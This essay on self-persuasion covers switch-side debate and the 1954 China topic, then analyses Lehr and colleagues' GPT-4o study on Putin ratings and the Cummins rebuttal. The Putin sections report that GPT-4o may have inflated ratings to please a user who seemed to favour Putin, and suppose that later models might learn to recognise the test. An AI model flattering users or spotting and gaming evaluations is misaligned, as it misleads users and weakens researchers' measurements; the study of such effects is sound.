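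General reminders may not help much. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students a side in a classroom exercise and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes of the assignment, their predictions substantially favoured their own side. Reminding them that a prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy made no difference. Babcock and Loewenstein, however, report that researchers can reduce negotiators' bias and that more negotiators then settle.

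## Whether arguing both sides weakens students' convictions

Every round of the tournaments in *Self-Persuasion* had a new motion, so no debater argued both sides of the same question. Students in American policy debate do argue both sides, a practice called *switch-side debate*. They spend a year researching one policy question, called the resolution (*Talking At Cross Purposes*, 2006). The J.W. Patterson Foundation's handbook for school debaters, *2020 Debate 101* (2020), tells students to expect four to eight rounds at a tournament and to switch sides between them, so a team might argue for the resolution in round one and against it in round two. Students have to prepare both cases, and they know while they defend one that they will soon have to attack it.

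People complained about students arguing both sides before anyone tried to measure the effects. In 1910, The Harvard Crimson's *To the Debaters* congratulated Harvard's teams on winning on both sides of the same question, but remarked that this left one in doubt about whether an income tax was right or wrong. In 1927, the paper's *Rebuttal* pleaded guilty on the college's behalf to a similar charge from a Doctor Mangun, who objected that Harvard had beaten Yale arguing one side and then Princeton arguing the other.

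### The China topic of 1954

The national college debate resolution for 1954–55 was that the United States should extend diplomatic recognition to the Communist government of China. This contradicted American policy, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communist sympathisers had made it dangerous to support publicly. West Point, Annapolis and the Merchant Marine Academy banned the topic, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954). So did four state teachers' colleges in Nebraska. The president of the college at Kearney told Time magazine that students should not "spend half their time arguing the Communist side".

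Some opponents of the topic feared that students who argued for recognition would become more open to communist propaganda, which is a worry about self-persuasion. But most of the reasons colleges and officials gave were about what other people would think. *'See It Now' May Picture Winstead* (1954), from Wake Forest College's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, reports several of these reasons. The Army didn't want cadets debating a controversial subject on which the country already had a policy. The Navy thought that arguing for recognition amounted to upholding the communist party line, and that it would expose midshipmen to misrepresentation and give the other side propaganda. Roanoke College reportedly refused to argue for recognition because it might be dangerous for the students. A congressman had just warned one debater that quotations from his speeches could embarrass him for life.

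West Point offered to debate farm subsidies instead. *The New York Times* pointed out that subsidies were also controversial and that the government had had a policy on them for over twenty years. When the Naval Academy proposed a different topic to Dartmouth, the Dartmouth debaters unanimously refused, saying that accepting would mean approving of the ban. The Speech Association of America kept the resolution, and the National Debate Tournament used it at West Point in April 1955. The leading teams each debated eight preliminary rounds there. If sides were balanced in the usual way, each team would have argued for recognition four times and against it four times.

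### Murphy's objection

Greene and Hicks note in *Debating Conviction* that people argued about the China topic mainly as a question of free speech and paid little attention to whether students should switch sides. Richard Murphy raised that question in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides*, published in *The Speech Teacher* in 1957. He argued that debate is a form of public speaking and that a "public statement is a public commitment", so a speaker should study and discuss a question until he knows where he stands, and then argue for that position. Murphy objected to tournaments that required entrants to speak for both sides whatever they believed, but not to students learning the arguments on both sides.

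Instead of making students switch sides, some tournaments let a college send four debaters, two to argue for the resolution throughout and two to argue against it. But this needs enough willing people on each side, which would have been hard to arrange for recognising China in 1954. Also, if students argue only what they believe, Congress can learn a student's opinion from her speech for recognition. Having everyone argue both sides gives some protection to students with unpopular views, because their speeches don't reveal what they think.

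Murphy's opponents replied that a tournament round is an exercise in which students can try out arguments and beliefs, and that those present understand this. That was a fair description of most rounds by the 1950s, because a single expert judge had largely replaced the public audience. The judge's job was to assess the case, so he or she had no reason to take the speech as a pledge. The congressman's letter shows that people outside the room might not understand this, especially if they read only a quotation.

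An audience that understands the exercise isn't misled, but arguing a position may still change the speaker's own attitudes. The students in the 2024 replication knew that someone else had chosen the position they were arguing, and their attitudes still moved towards it.

### Tolerance, tested conviction and detachment

Later writers disagreed about whether a change in the speaker would be bad. Dennis Day argued in 1966 that the real threat to democracy came from "true believers", and that making students argue against their own convictions was the best way to combat fanaticism. He thought students would learn to state other people's convictions well and become committed to debate as a way of making decisions. On this view, the exercise is partly meant to loosen students' own convictions somewhat.

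Star Muir's *A Defense of the Ethics of Contemporary Debate* (1993) argues that students can become tolerant without giving up their convictions. Muir thought that switching sides lets students take an opposing view seriously without the moral risks of acting on it, and that firm commitment should come from examining several perspectives. Making the best case against her own view shows a student which of her reasons hold up. Steiner and Panetta (2021) draw on Muir to argue that switching sides teaches students to understand and evaluate evidence as well as to speak persuasively.

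Ronald Walter Greene and Darrin Hicks are more critical in their 2005 article *Lost Convictions*. They distinguish first-order convictions, such as a belief that abortion is wrong, from second-order convictions, such as a belief in free and open debate. They argue that switch-side debate trains students to detach their feelings from the first kind and attach them to the second. They compare this to the way an art critic must stop simply enjoying a painting and learn to take pleasure in assessing it. In their view, both kinds of training teach people to keep a professional distance from what they judge, and this distance has helped an educated class present its judgements as impartial. They also link the defence of debate to the Cold War, when Americans cited free speech as proof that their society was exceptional.

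They worry that the practice presents one liberal view of citizenship as if it were neutral, and so makes other views harder to consider. They weren't agreeing with Murphy, and they say explicitly that they don't think debaters should argue only from first-order convictions. Lawrence Grandpre, whose criticism of debate they discuss, gives a more concrete example of detachment. A team can treat Black suffering as a reason for or against a policy, use it to win, and drop it when the round ends.

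Eric English and colleagues answered in 2007 that debating both sides helps students break down "us versus them" thinking, and that the decision to keep the China topic may even have helped restrain McCarthyism. Greene and Hicks reply that this equates conviction with fundamentalism. Mitchell (2010), in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, points to government agencies that use debating exercises in intelligence assessment and policy planning to encourage critical thinking. This suggests that the technique is useful outside universities. But the example doesn't answer the complaint about class, because intelligence analysts are the kind of professionals Greene and Hicks had in mind.

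Debaters soon brought the argument into their own rounds. *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on the debate blog The 3NR, describes teams quoting *Lost Convictions* to criticise the format they were competing in, and gives their opponents material for a reply.

Students also don't always have to argue for something they reject when they are assigned a side. Critics sometimes ask whether a resolution about slavery would require someone to defend slavery. The University of Georgia's *The Project and Switch Side Debate* replies that many questions have more than two sides, and encourages teams to look for ways to say what they want within the topic. For example, a student who despised the Chinese government could have argued for recognising it by saying that it is easier to negotiate with a government one recognises. If debaters often find a case they can accept, they argue against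 their own beliefs less often than critics assume.

### Changing sides, weaker views and indifference to truth

The dispute conflates three possible effects, each of which needs a different measurement. Suppose a student marks 3 on a nine-point scale of support for recognising China. After a season of debate, she might mark 7, which would mean she had changed sides. She might mark 4, or mark 3 again but feel less sure of it, which would mean she held her view more weakly. Or her opinion might be unchanged, but she might care less about whether what she says is true.

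The best evidence on whether people change sides comes from those who argued only one side. Both the tournament debaters and the students in the 2024 replication moved only slightly towards their assigned side. Budesheim and Lundquist (1999), in *Consider the Opposite*, studied debates in psychology classes. Students who defended the view they already held tended to keep it, while those who argued against their own view tended to move towards the side they had argued. This is the same pattern as in the other two groups, and it gives teachers a reason to assign students the side they don't favour. We can't tell from it what happens to a student who then argues the other side.

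Debaters have denied that arguing an assigned side changes their beliefs. "You don't adopt a set of beliefs that you don't accept," one told The Harvard Crimson in 1956. He may have been right about himself, but people often don't notice the small changes in their own opinions that the experiments are designed to detect.

There is some indirect evidence that debating makes views more moderate. The tournament debates seem to have reduced political disagreement, but the debaters also listened to the other side for an hour, which alone could have moderated their views. Elbing found a moderating effect only in people whose role opposed their attitude, but switch-side debaters also argue for the side they favour.

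A student who gives a moderate rating may also hold that view firmly, because someone can be certain that both sides have about equally strong arguments. To test Muir's claim, a researcher would need to ask students how sure they were and measure how much a new argument changed their views. If Muir is right, a debater might move from 3 to 4 and then be harder to shift than she was before.

There is the least evidence on whether arguing both sides affects how much students care about truth. The smaller bias in experienced tournament debaters' factual beliefs is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice makes people indifferent to facts, but it could also mean that people who care about facts are more likely to keep debating. An essay from the National Debate Coaches Association's *Debate and the Virtue of Intellectual Integrity* argues that debate encourages honest self-reflection when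 students practise it with intellectual integrity. That may well be true, but it only covers students who already have that integrity. A better test would measure whether debaters correct a false statistic that helps their side, or how much they will pay to find out whether a claim is true.

Long-term studies of debaters have mostly measured outcomes other than conviction. Schueler and Larned (2023), in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going*, compared Boston students' results before and after they joined a debate programme and found that their reading scores improved. This is useful evidence about skills, but it doesn't show whether the students came to hold their opinions more or less firmly.

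Self-selection makes long-term comparisons difficult. Students who choose to join debate teams may already enjoy seeing both sides of a question. Those who feel as Murphy did may never join, or may leave after the first tournament where they have to argue for something they find repugnant. The remaining debaters would then have looser convictions than their classmates even if debating had no effect on anyone. Following the same students over time helps, but people's views change a lot between the ages of 14 and 22 anyway, and a student may join a team because she has already begun to question what she thinks. Randomised long-term studies would avoid most of these problems, but they are scarce. A school with more applicants than places on its debate team could run one by assigning the places by lottery.

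### What self-persuasion predicts for both sides

If arguing one side moves a student towards it, arguing the other side should move her back. How far she moves back depends on how the two effects combine.

The simplest possibility is *cancellation*. Each speech moves her by a fixed amount, say half a point, so four speeches on each side leave her where she began. Another is *moderation*. Each speech moves her a fixed fraction of the way to the end of the scale she is arguing for:

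$$x_{\text{new}} = x + k\,(E - x)$$

Here *x* is the student's current rating, *E* is 9 when she argues for recognition and 1 when she argues against it, and *k* is the fraction of the distance to *E* that she moves. If *k* is 0.1, a student at 3 moves up to 3.6 when she argues for recognition, then down only to 3.34 when she argues against it, because 3 is farther from 9 than 3.6 is from 1. Over many rounds, her rating drifts towards the middle of the scale.

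The remaining possibility is that only the *last side* a student argued affects her rating, because those arguments are freshest in her mind. Each speech would then replace the effect of the one before it. The table gives the ratings of two invented students after eight alternating rounds. Its last row assumes that the latest speech shifts a rating by half a point.

| | Starts at 3, last speech against | Starts at 3, last speech for | Starts at 7, last speech against | Starts at 7, last speech for |
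|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Moderation | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Last side | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Neither student crosses the midpoint of 5 in any of these cases, but with moderation the distance between them falls from 4 points to about 1.7. A season of debate could therefore greatly reduce disagreement without changing which side anyone is on.

The theories of self-persuasion predict different outcomes. Under biased scanning, the outcome depends on what the student remembers. If she remembers what she found for both sides, her view should become more moderate, because she probably began with more reasons for her own. If she has forgotten the earlier arguments, she should favour the side she argued last. Self-perception theory predicts little change, since someone who argues both sides on instruction gives no sign of what she thinks. If people believe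 their case because believing it helps them persuade others, as von Hippel and Trivers suggest, a student should lean towards the side she is about to argue, even if she has just argued the opposite.

The side a student argues first might also have a lasting advantage. In a study by Babcock and colleagues, negotiators were more biased when they learned their role before reading the evidence. But switch-side debaters know from the start of the year that they will have to argue both sides, so they have less reason to read selectively.

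In the tournaments, most of the gap in factual beliefs lasted until the second day, after debaters had argued other motions, which is some evidence against the last-side prediction. If the effect of a speech lasts that long, a second speech on the same question would probably strengthen or weaken it rather than replace it. Arguing the opposite side might still remove more of the effect than arguing about something unrelated.

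An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning students to argue for and then against, against and then for, the same side twice, or neither side. Researchers would ask students to rate their position and how certain they are of it before the first speech, after each speech and again some weeks later. A difference between the two groups that switched sides would be an effect of order. If both groups ended closer to the middle than the students who argued neither side, that would be moderation.

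## GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin after writing essays about him

In the autumn of 2024, Lehr and colleagues ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. They took advantage of the fact that a language model can write hundreds of essays for and against the same politician within days, each in a fresh context. They tested whether GPT-4o's stated evaluation of Vladimir Putin would shift toward the position it had just argued, and whether the effect would be stronger when they told it that the choice of essay was its own. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 and soon drew a published rebuttal.

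### The request, the essay and the ratings

Each conversation began with a request for an essay of about 600 words. The researchers said that they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted essays presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which kind to write, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. Experimenters use much the same wording with students to make them feel free to choose while steering them towards one side. In the control conversations, the researchers asked for an essay on the normal distribution (the bell curve).

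After GPT-4o wrote the essay, the researchers thanked it and announced an "unrelated task". They asked it not to base its answers on the essay but to give its "true perceptions based on your broad knowledge of Putin and the world". These instructions were meant to reduce demand characteristics. A user who asks for an essay praising Putin may well like him, and a model that tailors its answers to its user might then rate him more highly.

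GPT-4o then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on four questions: how good a leader he is, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. Higher numbers were always more favourable. To keep earlier ratings from influencing later ones, the researchers asked one question, recorded the answer, then used ChatGPT's message-editing feature to replace that question with the next. Each rating therefore came from a context that contained the essay but none of the other ratings.

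In pilot studies, GPT-4o seemed to give lower ratings on some ChatGPT accounts and days than on others, perhaps because OpenAI was testing several versions at once. If all the anti-Putin essays had come from an account where ratings happened to be low, the result would have looked like self-persuasion. The researchers therefore ran the conversations in sets, one per condition, with each set on the same account and day. They also turned off ChatGPT's memory, and discarded and reran the rare conversations in which GPT-4o refused part of the task.

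GPT-4o sometimes described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, and then gave him 3.5. The researchers had not expected this, so they scored the words and the numbers separately and averaged the two. They chose this method after seeing the answers, so it was not in their preregistered plan, but they report the results for the words, the numbers and the average, and these mostly agree.

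Study 1 had 150 conversations, 50 each for pro-Putin, anti-Putin and control essays. GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing pro-Putin essays than after control essays (*d* = 2.16), and lower after anti-Putin essays (*d* = 1.80). Lehr and colleagues accept that context carry-over alone could explain this result.

### What choice added

Study 2 tried to distinguish carry-over from a more humanlike process. The researchers ran 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the choice wording from Study 1. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it must write a particular essay and repeated the demand at the end, for example with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They reasoned that carry-over should depend on the essay and not on whether the model had apparently chosen to write it, so if choice made a difference, carry-over couldn't be the whole explanation.

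Each score in the table combines the four ratings. A score of 0 is the average over all 900 conversations, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each *d* is the difference from the control essays with the same choice wording.

| Essay | No choice: average | No choice: *d* from control | Choice: average | Choice: *d* from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
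| Control | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Anti-Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |
| Gap between pro and anti | 1.76 | | 2.32 | |

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin after pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays were 1.76 units apart when the researchers assigned the essay and 2.32 units apart when the prompt offered a choice. About three quarters of the larger gap therefore appeared without choice. Lehr and colleagues say that so much change without choice is atypical of people, and they suggest that carry-over may be responsible. The older experiments support that comparison, but students in the 39-laboratory replication changed their attitudes just as much without a choice as with one.

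Choice raised the ratings after pro-Putin essays by 0.40 units (*d* = 0.98) but lowered them after anti-Putin essays by only 0.17 (*d* = 0.25). The 0.17-unit drop is statistically significant in the combined scoring and in the scoring based on GPT-4o's words alone, but not in the scoring based on its numbers alone (*P* = 0.07). The two values of *d* differ partly because ratings after anti-Putin essays varied more from run to run. If they had varied as little as the ratings after pro-Putin essays, 0.17 units would have given a *d* of about 0.42.

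Lehr and colleagues also argue that the choice wording made GPT-4o slightly more favourable to Putin whatever it wrote. This would inflate the rise after pro-Putin essays and hide part of the fall after anti-Putin ones. The control ratings were 0.10 units higher with choice than without. Relative to the controls, choice added 0.29 units to the effect of a pro-Putin essay and 0.27 to the effect of an anti-Putin essay, both statistically significant. The correction is reasonable, but the difference between the two control groups could be chance (*P* = 0.08). It is also hard to see why being allowed to choose an angle for an essay on the normal distribution would improve ratings of Putin.

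### From standard deviations to scale points

Lehr and colleagues call these effect sizes enormous and note that research on people doesn't produce effects this large. But *d* is a poor guide to how far the ratings moved. The averages on the original seven-point scales, given in the supporting information, look less dramatic.

| Rating of Putin (1 to 7) | Pro, no choice | Pro, choice | Control, no choice | Control, choice | Anti, no choice | Anti, choice |
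|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.22 | 4.55 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 3.24 | 3.10 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 3.82 | 4.37 | 2.84 | 2.85 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| Economic policies | 5.13 | 5.18 | 4.33 | 4.35 | 4.19 | 3.92 |
| Vision | 5.19 | 5.27 | 5.11 | 5.18 | 4.48 | 4.50 |
| Average of the four | 4.59 | 4.84 | 4.00 | 4.05 | 3.55 | 3.45 |

In the choice condition, writing a pro-Putin essay raised GPT-4o's average rating of Putin by 0.79 points relative to the control, and writing an anti-Putin essay lowered it by 0.60. Ratings of his overall leadership ranged from 3.10, about "slightly bad", to 4.55, between "neither good nor bad" and "slightly good". The choice effect with a *d* of 0.98 was a quarter of a point, and the effect with a *d* of 0.25 was a tenth of a point.

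The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports shifts of 1.5 points on leadership and two points on Putin's effect on Russia. These figures are correct, but they compare ratings after pro-Putin essays with ratings after anti-Putin essays, so they combine movement in both directions. They also come from the choice conditions and from the two questions on which ratings moved most. The comparable figure for vision is 0.77 points.

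The choice effect also appears uneven across individual questions. On overall leadership, choice strengthened the effect of both kinds of essay. On Putin's effect on Russia, it strengthened only the effect of pro-Putin essays, by more than half a point, and ratings after anti-Putin essays were the same with or without choice. On economic policy, it strengthened only the effect of anti-Putin essays. On vision, it made no clear difference for either kind. If a general push towards consistency caused the choice effect, one would expect it to be more even across questions.

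GPT-4o's *d* is large partly because its answers varied little, as a comparison with the students in the 2024 replication shows. Students who had argued for a policy rated it 0.46 points higher than students who had written about other topics, which is about 6% of the nine-point scale's range and a *d* of 0.26. GPT-4o's leadership rating rose by 0.72 points after it wrote a pro-Putin essay in the choice condition, which is 12% of its seven-point scale's range and a *d* of 1.50. As a share of the scale, the model's shift was about twice the students', but its *d* was nearly six times theirs. If its answers had been as spread out as the students', the same shift would have given a *d* of about 0.54.

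The students' ratings vary because people differ, while GPT-4o's vary mostly because it chooses words partly at random. A large *d* for GPT-4o therefore means that the essay changes the rating in nearly every run, even if the change is small. Averaging the answers to four questions increases *d* further because some of their randomness cancels out.

In one pilot study, ratings of Putin's effect on Russia averaged 4.93 after freely chosen pro-Putin essays and 2.03 after anti-Putin ones. The 2.9-point gap is big, but *d* was 18.8 mostly because the answers barely varied within each group. In another pilot, about the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, all 15 ratings after freely chosen favourable essays were 5 and all 10 control ratings were 4, so *d* couldn't be calculated.

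Nor does the large number of runs show that the pattern would survive a different wording, a different politician or a different model.

### Were the freely chosen essays better?

The choice wording may have produced a larger shift only because it led GPT-4o to write stronger essays. To check, Lehr and colleagues gave all 600 essays about Putin to Claude 3.5, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Claude rated how highly the writer seemed to think of Putin, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the essay was, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find its argument.

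The researchers originally wanted to ask Claude directly how persuasive each essay was. In an early trial, however, Claude consistently refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive, and its persuasiveness ratings seemed to fall as the essays grew more positive. They used the question about a like-minded reader instead, hoping that Claude would judge the argument rather than its conclusion.

Pro-Putin essays were slightly more positive with choice than without (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7), which could help to explain why GPT-4o then rated Putin higher. But anti-Putin essays were slightly less negative with choice (1.14 against 1.04), and GPT-4o then rated Putin lower, so the essays' tone can't have produced the choice effect on that side. When the researchers adjusted for all four of Claude's ratings of the essays, the extra gap due to choice fell only from 0.56 to 0.53 units.

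This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, though the check is fairly coarse. Nearly all the essays scored close to 7 for clarity, so that rating could hardly distinguish between them. None of the ratings recorded which arguments an essay used. For example, an essay praising Putin's economic record might raise the economic rating more than an equally positive essay about national pride would.

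The check also covers only the essays, but the request stays in the conversation and GPT-4o computes its ratings from both. The choice prompt mentions good and bad leaders and includes a polite explanation of which essays are in short supply. The no-choice prompt uses "must" and "I insist" and names the required side several times. The prompts therefore differ in tone and repetition as well as in whether they offer a choice, and any of these differences could affect the ratings.

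### How much depended on the wording

Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilot studies before the main experiment and describe them all in the supporting information. In every pilot, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The choice effect appeared in the first two pilots but was unclear in the third, which asked about Putin's leadership style, and the fourth, which was about Chinese president Xi Jinping. By then OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4o, and the researchers worried that the update had weakened the effect.

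The researchers therefore added a step in five small pilots. After the essay, they asked GPT-4o to agree either that it had freely chosen to write it or that it had not. The choice effect was now statistically significant in four of the five, by at least one of their tests. The exception was again leadership style.

The two pilots on Xi, each with 20 conversations per condition, suggest that the added question made the choice effect clearer by weakening the response to ordered essays rather than strengthening the response to chosen ones. Without the question, ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 2.18 points under no choice and 2.35 points under choice. With it, the gaps fell to 1.03 and 1.95 points.

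Study 2 compared a prompt that stressed freedom with one that stressed compulsion, and it had no condition that left out both. Lehr and colleagues say that choice amplified the change in attitude, but the same results could mean that compulsion reduced the essay's effect. Readers similarly discount a celebrity's praise for a product when they know she was paid.

The instruction to give "true perceptions" seems to have had a similar effect. Lehr and colleagues ran the experiment without it and then with it, again with 20 conversations per condition. Without the instruction, the gap in ratings between pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays was 87% as large under no choice as under choice. With the instruction, it was 63% as large. They think an order to praise Putin had suggested that the user liked him, so GPT-4o had inflated its ratings to please the user, and that the instruction stopped this.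 They kept it for the main experiment.

Choosing the version of a method that gives the clearest result is normal in pilot work, and testing it afterwards on a larger sample with a registered plan was the right way to guard against a fluke. But the main experiment estimates the choice effect under wording picked partly because it showed the effect clearly, so the effect might be smaller or absent with other reasonable wordings.

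The last pilot used OpenAI's API, which lets programs send prompts to a model directly. GPT-4o often refused to rate Putin there, especially after the control essays, so the researchers moved the main studies to the chat website. The pilot also tested two prompts that offered no choice of essay. One was the usual order to write an essay, and the other told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned one. In the conversations that produced ratings, the gap in ratings between pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays was 1.25 units after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a choice. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller after an order than after random assignment because the order made the lack of choice more obvious. The order's tone is another possible explanation, since only that prompt insisted on the essay.

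In the same pilot, Lehr and colleagues again asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen freely. This time it often answered that it hadn't, even after the choice prompt. They concede that this was partly correct, since the prompt steered it towards one essay. The gap after a choice was 2.22 units with the extra question and 2.15 without it, although they had expected such answers to weaken the choice effect. If that effect depended on GPT-4o representing itself as having chosen, its denials should have narrowed the gap. The groups were small, though, and some of the answers did acknowledge a choice.

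The Harvard Gazette article says that replications with Xi and El-Sisi confirmed the result. These were small pilots that the researchers ran before the Putin study, and their results were mixed. For Xi, a clear choice effect appeared only after the researchers added the question about choice. For El-Sisi, the effect appeared after favourable essays but not after unfavourable ones.

### Essays that GPT-4o had not written

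Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to both the reasoning and the interpretation of Lehr and colleagues, who had treated the context window and a humanlike drive for consistency as two possible explanations. Cummins and colleagues reply that everything in a conversation affects a model through its context window, including the words "freely choose". Calling a result a context-window effect therefore doesn't rule out any other explanation, and an effect of choice can't be evidence against it.

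Cummins and colleagues add that formatting changes a human reader would barely notice can dramatically alter a language model's answers. If adding a colon can change an answer, it is not very surprising that "you can freely choose" and "I insist" lead to different answers, and nobody would explain the colon's effect by saying that the model has a self. They think Lehr and colleagues offer no evidence that the effect they found is of a different kind.

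If dissonance explained the ratings, it should matter whether GPT-4o wrote the essay itself, because dissonance comes from a conflict between one's views and one's own acts. The critics, Cummins and colleagues, tested this by repeating Study 1 three times. In each version, either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. They ran one version through the chat website, one through the API, and one by sending the entire exchange as a single block of text with labels showing who had written what. In all three, the ratings followed the slant of the essay, whoever had written it. Cummins and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was responding to its context in general and not resolving a conflict with its own behaviour.

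This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't require self-persuasion. Janis and King made the same comparison in 1954, between producing a case and passively receiving one. If a pasted essay also moves the ratings, then producing the essay can't be necessary, though it could still add something. People also change their minds after reading other people's arguments, but that doesn't prove that arguing has no effect of its own. Showing that authorship makes no difference would require comparing the sizes of the effects in the two conditions, ideally with the same essays in each.

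Cummins and colleagues repeated only Study 1, in which every prompt offered a choice, so they didn't test the choice effect. Lehr and colleagues had based their case on that effect and had already acknowledged that carry-over might explain Study 1. The critics' only argument against the choice effect is the general one about sensitivity to prompts.

That argument has some force but doesn't fully explain the pattern. An arbitrary quirk of wording could raise or lower the ratings, but it would probably have the same effect after both kinds of essay. In Study 2, ratings under the choice wording were higher after pro-Putin essays and lower after anti-Putin essays. The wider gap between the two also appeared in several pilots with other wordings. The pattern seems to have a systematic cause, even if that cause has nothing to do with a self. A larger set of prompts would help, with dozens that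 offer a choice, dozens that withhold one, and some that do neither.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They point out that their article described the model as mimicking humanlike dissonance and said that the results don't indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say "invalidate" the critics' evidence. To sustain the dissonance interpretation, such data would have to show that an essay changes GPT-4o's ratings more when the model wrote it than when a user supplied the same text. Evidence that the choice wording has an effect only when the model wrote the essay would be even stronger support.

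### Competing explanations of the ratings

Context carry-over is the simplest explanation for most of the shift. It predicts that ratings will follow an essay even when the model didn't choose it or didn't write it, and both predictions were correct. It also explains why asking for "true perceptions" didn't eliminate the effect, since the essay stays in the context. It explains the choice effect less well. The choice wording is also part of the context, but that doesn't predict which way the wording will push the ratings.

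Perhaps GPT-4o's ratings instead reflect what the user seems to want. Lehr and colleagues observe that it rates Putin more favourably if the user has earlier called him an underrated leader. A request for a pro-Putin essay may be a weaker hint of the same kind, which could explain part of the shift in every condition. It doesn't easily explain the choice effect, because a user who insists on praise for Putin gives a stronger hint than one who explains that there are already enough critical essays. The no-choice prompts should then have produced the larger gap, but they produced the smaller one.

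GPT-4o may also show the choice effect because it imitates a pattern in human writing. It learned to predict text written by people, and in most of that text someone who volunteers praise for a politician likes him, while someone who praises him because an employer demanded it may not. If GPT-4o picked up this difference, it would rate Putin more favourably after a freely chosen essay praising him than after an ordered one.

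A model could be working out what the writer of the text it is continuing probably thinks. People given Daryl Bem's description of the Stanford experiment correctly guessed the pattern of its results by reasoning in a similar way about the participants. This account also fits the pilots on Xi, in which stressing the lack of choice reduced the essay's effect.

GPT-4o may also have imitated published accounts of dissonance experiments. Textbooks and articles have described these experiments for more than sixty years, and nearly all say that free choice increases attitude change. The prompts in Study 2 closely resemble the experiments' instructions, so the model may have reproduced the result that usually follows such instructions in print. Its ratings fit the textbook accounts better than the students in the 2024 replication did, because choice made no difference to the students' attitudes.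 If the model had learned how people behave in these experiments rather than how psychologists describe them, one might have expected little or no choice effect. Lehr and colleagues say in the Harvard Gazette that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language in the way that biases about groups are, but models do learn from text that describes it.

Lehr and colleagues favour a stronger conclusion. They argue that choice matters in people because the choice belongs to a self. If choice also affects GPT-4o's ratings, the model must have some agent as a point of reference, which they call a "functional analog" of a human self. They don't claim that the model is conscious or feels discomfort, and they think the effect is most likely a kind of "emergent mimicry". Mahzarin Banaji, one of the two lead researchers, is bolder in the Harvard Gazette, where she says that a machine ought to be indifferent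 to whether it followed an order or made its own choice, but that GPT was not.

The argument is weak where it moves from *an* agent to a *self*. Bem's onlookers were also sensitive to the circumstances in which another person had spoken. To reproduce the choice effect, GPT-4o needs information about whether the essay's writer was free, which the prompt supplies, but it needn't treat that writer as itself. One could test this by showing it a conversation in which a named person writes the essay, freely or under orders, and asking it to predict that person's ratings of Putin. If the predictions showed the same choice effect, there would be little reason to explain the effect in terms of a self.

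A defender could answer that a functional analog of selfhood is no more than this. When ChatGPT answers a question, it writes as a character, the assistant. If the character's apparent choices affect what it says later, then its past serves some of the functions that a self serves in people. Read this way, the claim is defensible and compatible with the imitation account, but it is much weaker than "kernels of selfhood" suggests.

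The word "dissonance" is harder to defend, because it requires a conflict between the essay and what the writer thought before. The January 2025 preprint used "cognitive consistency" in its title, a term that covers several theories, and the published version changed this to "cognitive dissonance". The control ratings, which are the nearest thing to GPT-4o's prior view, were already below the midpoint for leadership (about 3.8) and for Putin's effect on Russia (about 2.8). An anti-Putin essay therefore mostly agreed with the model's usual answers to those questions, leaving little conflict to resolve. Both ratings still fell after the anti-Putin essays, and the leadership rating fell further in the choice condition.

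Self-perception theory better explains the shift after the anti-Putin essays, since it applies to positions close to one's own and doesn't require discomfort. Carry-over and imitation can explain it too. The pro-Putin essays did go against the control ratings on leadership and on Russia, so dissonance could still explain that half of the experiment. But the experiment didn't measure discomfort or any proxy for it, and the explanations that don't require discomfort cover both halves.

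### Other models

All of these results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The repeats by Cummins and colleagues support the finding that its ratings shift toward the position of an essay in the conversation, and they extend it to the API and to essays supplied by the user. The evidence for a choice effect still comes only from Study 2 and the pilots, all run by the researchers who first reported the effect.

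There is no good reason to assume that newer models share either effect to the same degree. The control ratings, the refusals and possibly the strength of the choice effect varied between accounts, interfaces and versions of GPT-4o within a few months. Companies have since trained models with different methods and data, including text about this experiment. A later model that gave the same ratings after every essay might have a more stable view of Putin, or its training might have taught it to recognise the test.

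## How to tell whether a language model's view has changed

In the study by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o rated Putin while its essay about him was still in the conversation, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the essay had a lasting effect. Suppose a model rates higher tuition fees 3 out of 9 in a fresh context, writes an essay in favour of them, and then rates them 5. The change may last only for that conversation, and a user who opens a new one would get a 3 again. But if the chat product saves a note such as "concluded that higher fees are justified" and inserts it into that user's later conversations, the model might give that user a 4 while everyone else still gets a 3. The company may also train the model on the transcript, which would change its weights, and then every user might get a 5, even in a fresh context.

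### Why a fresh context restores the earlier answer

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write a model's stated view as a probability, the chance of answer *y* to question *x* given the accumulated context *c*. Adding the weights as θ gives

$$\text{before the essay: } p(y \mid x, \varnothing, \theta) \qquad \text{after the essay: } p(y \mid x, c, \theta)$$

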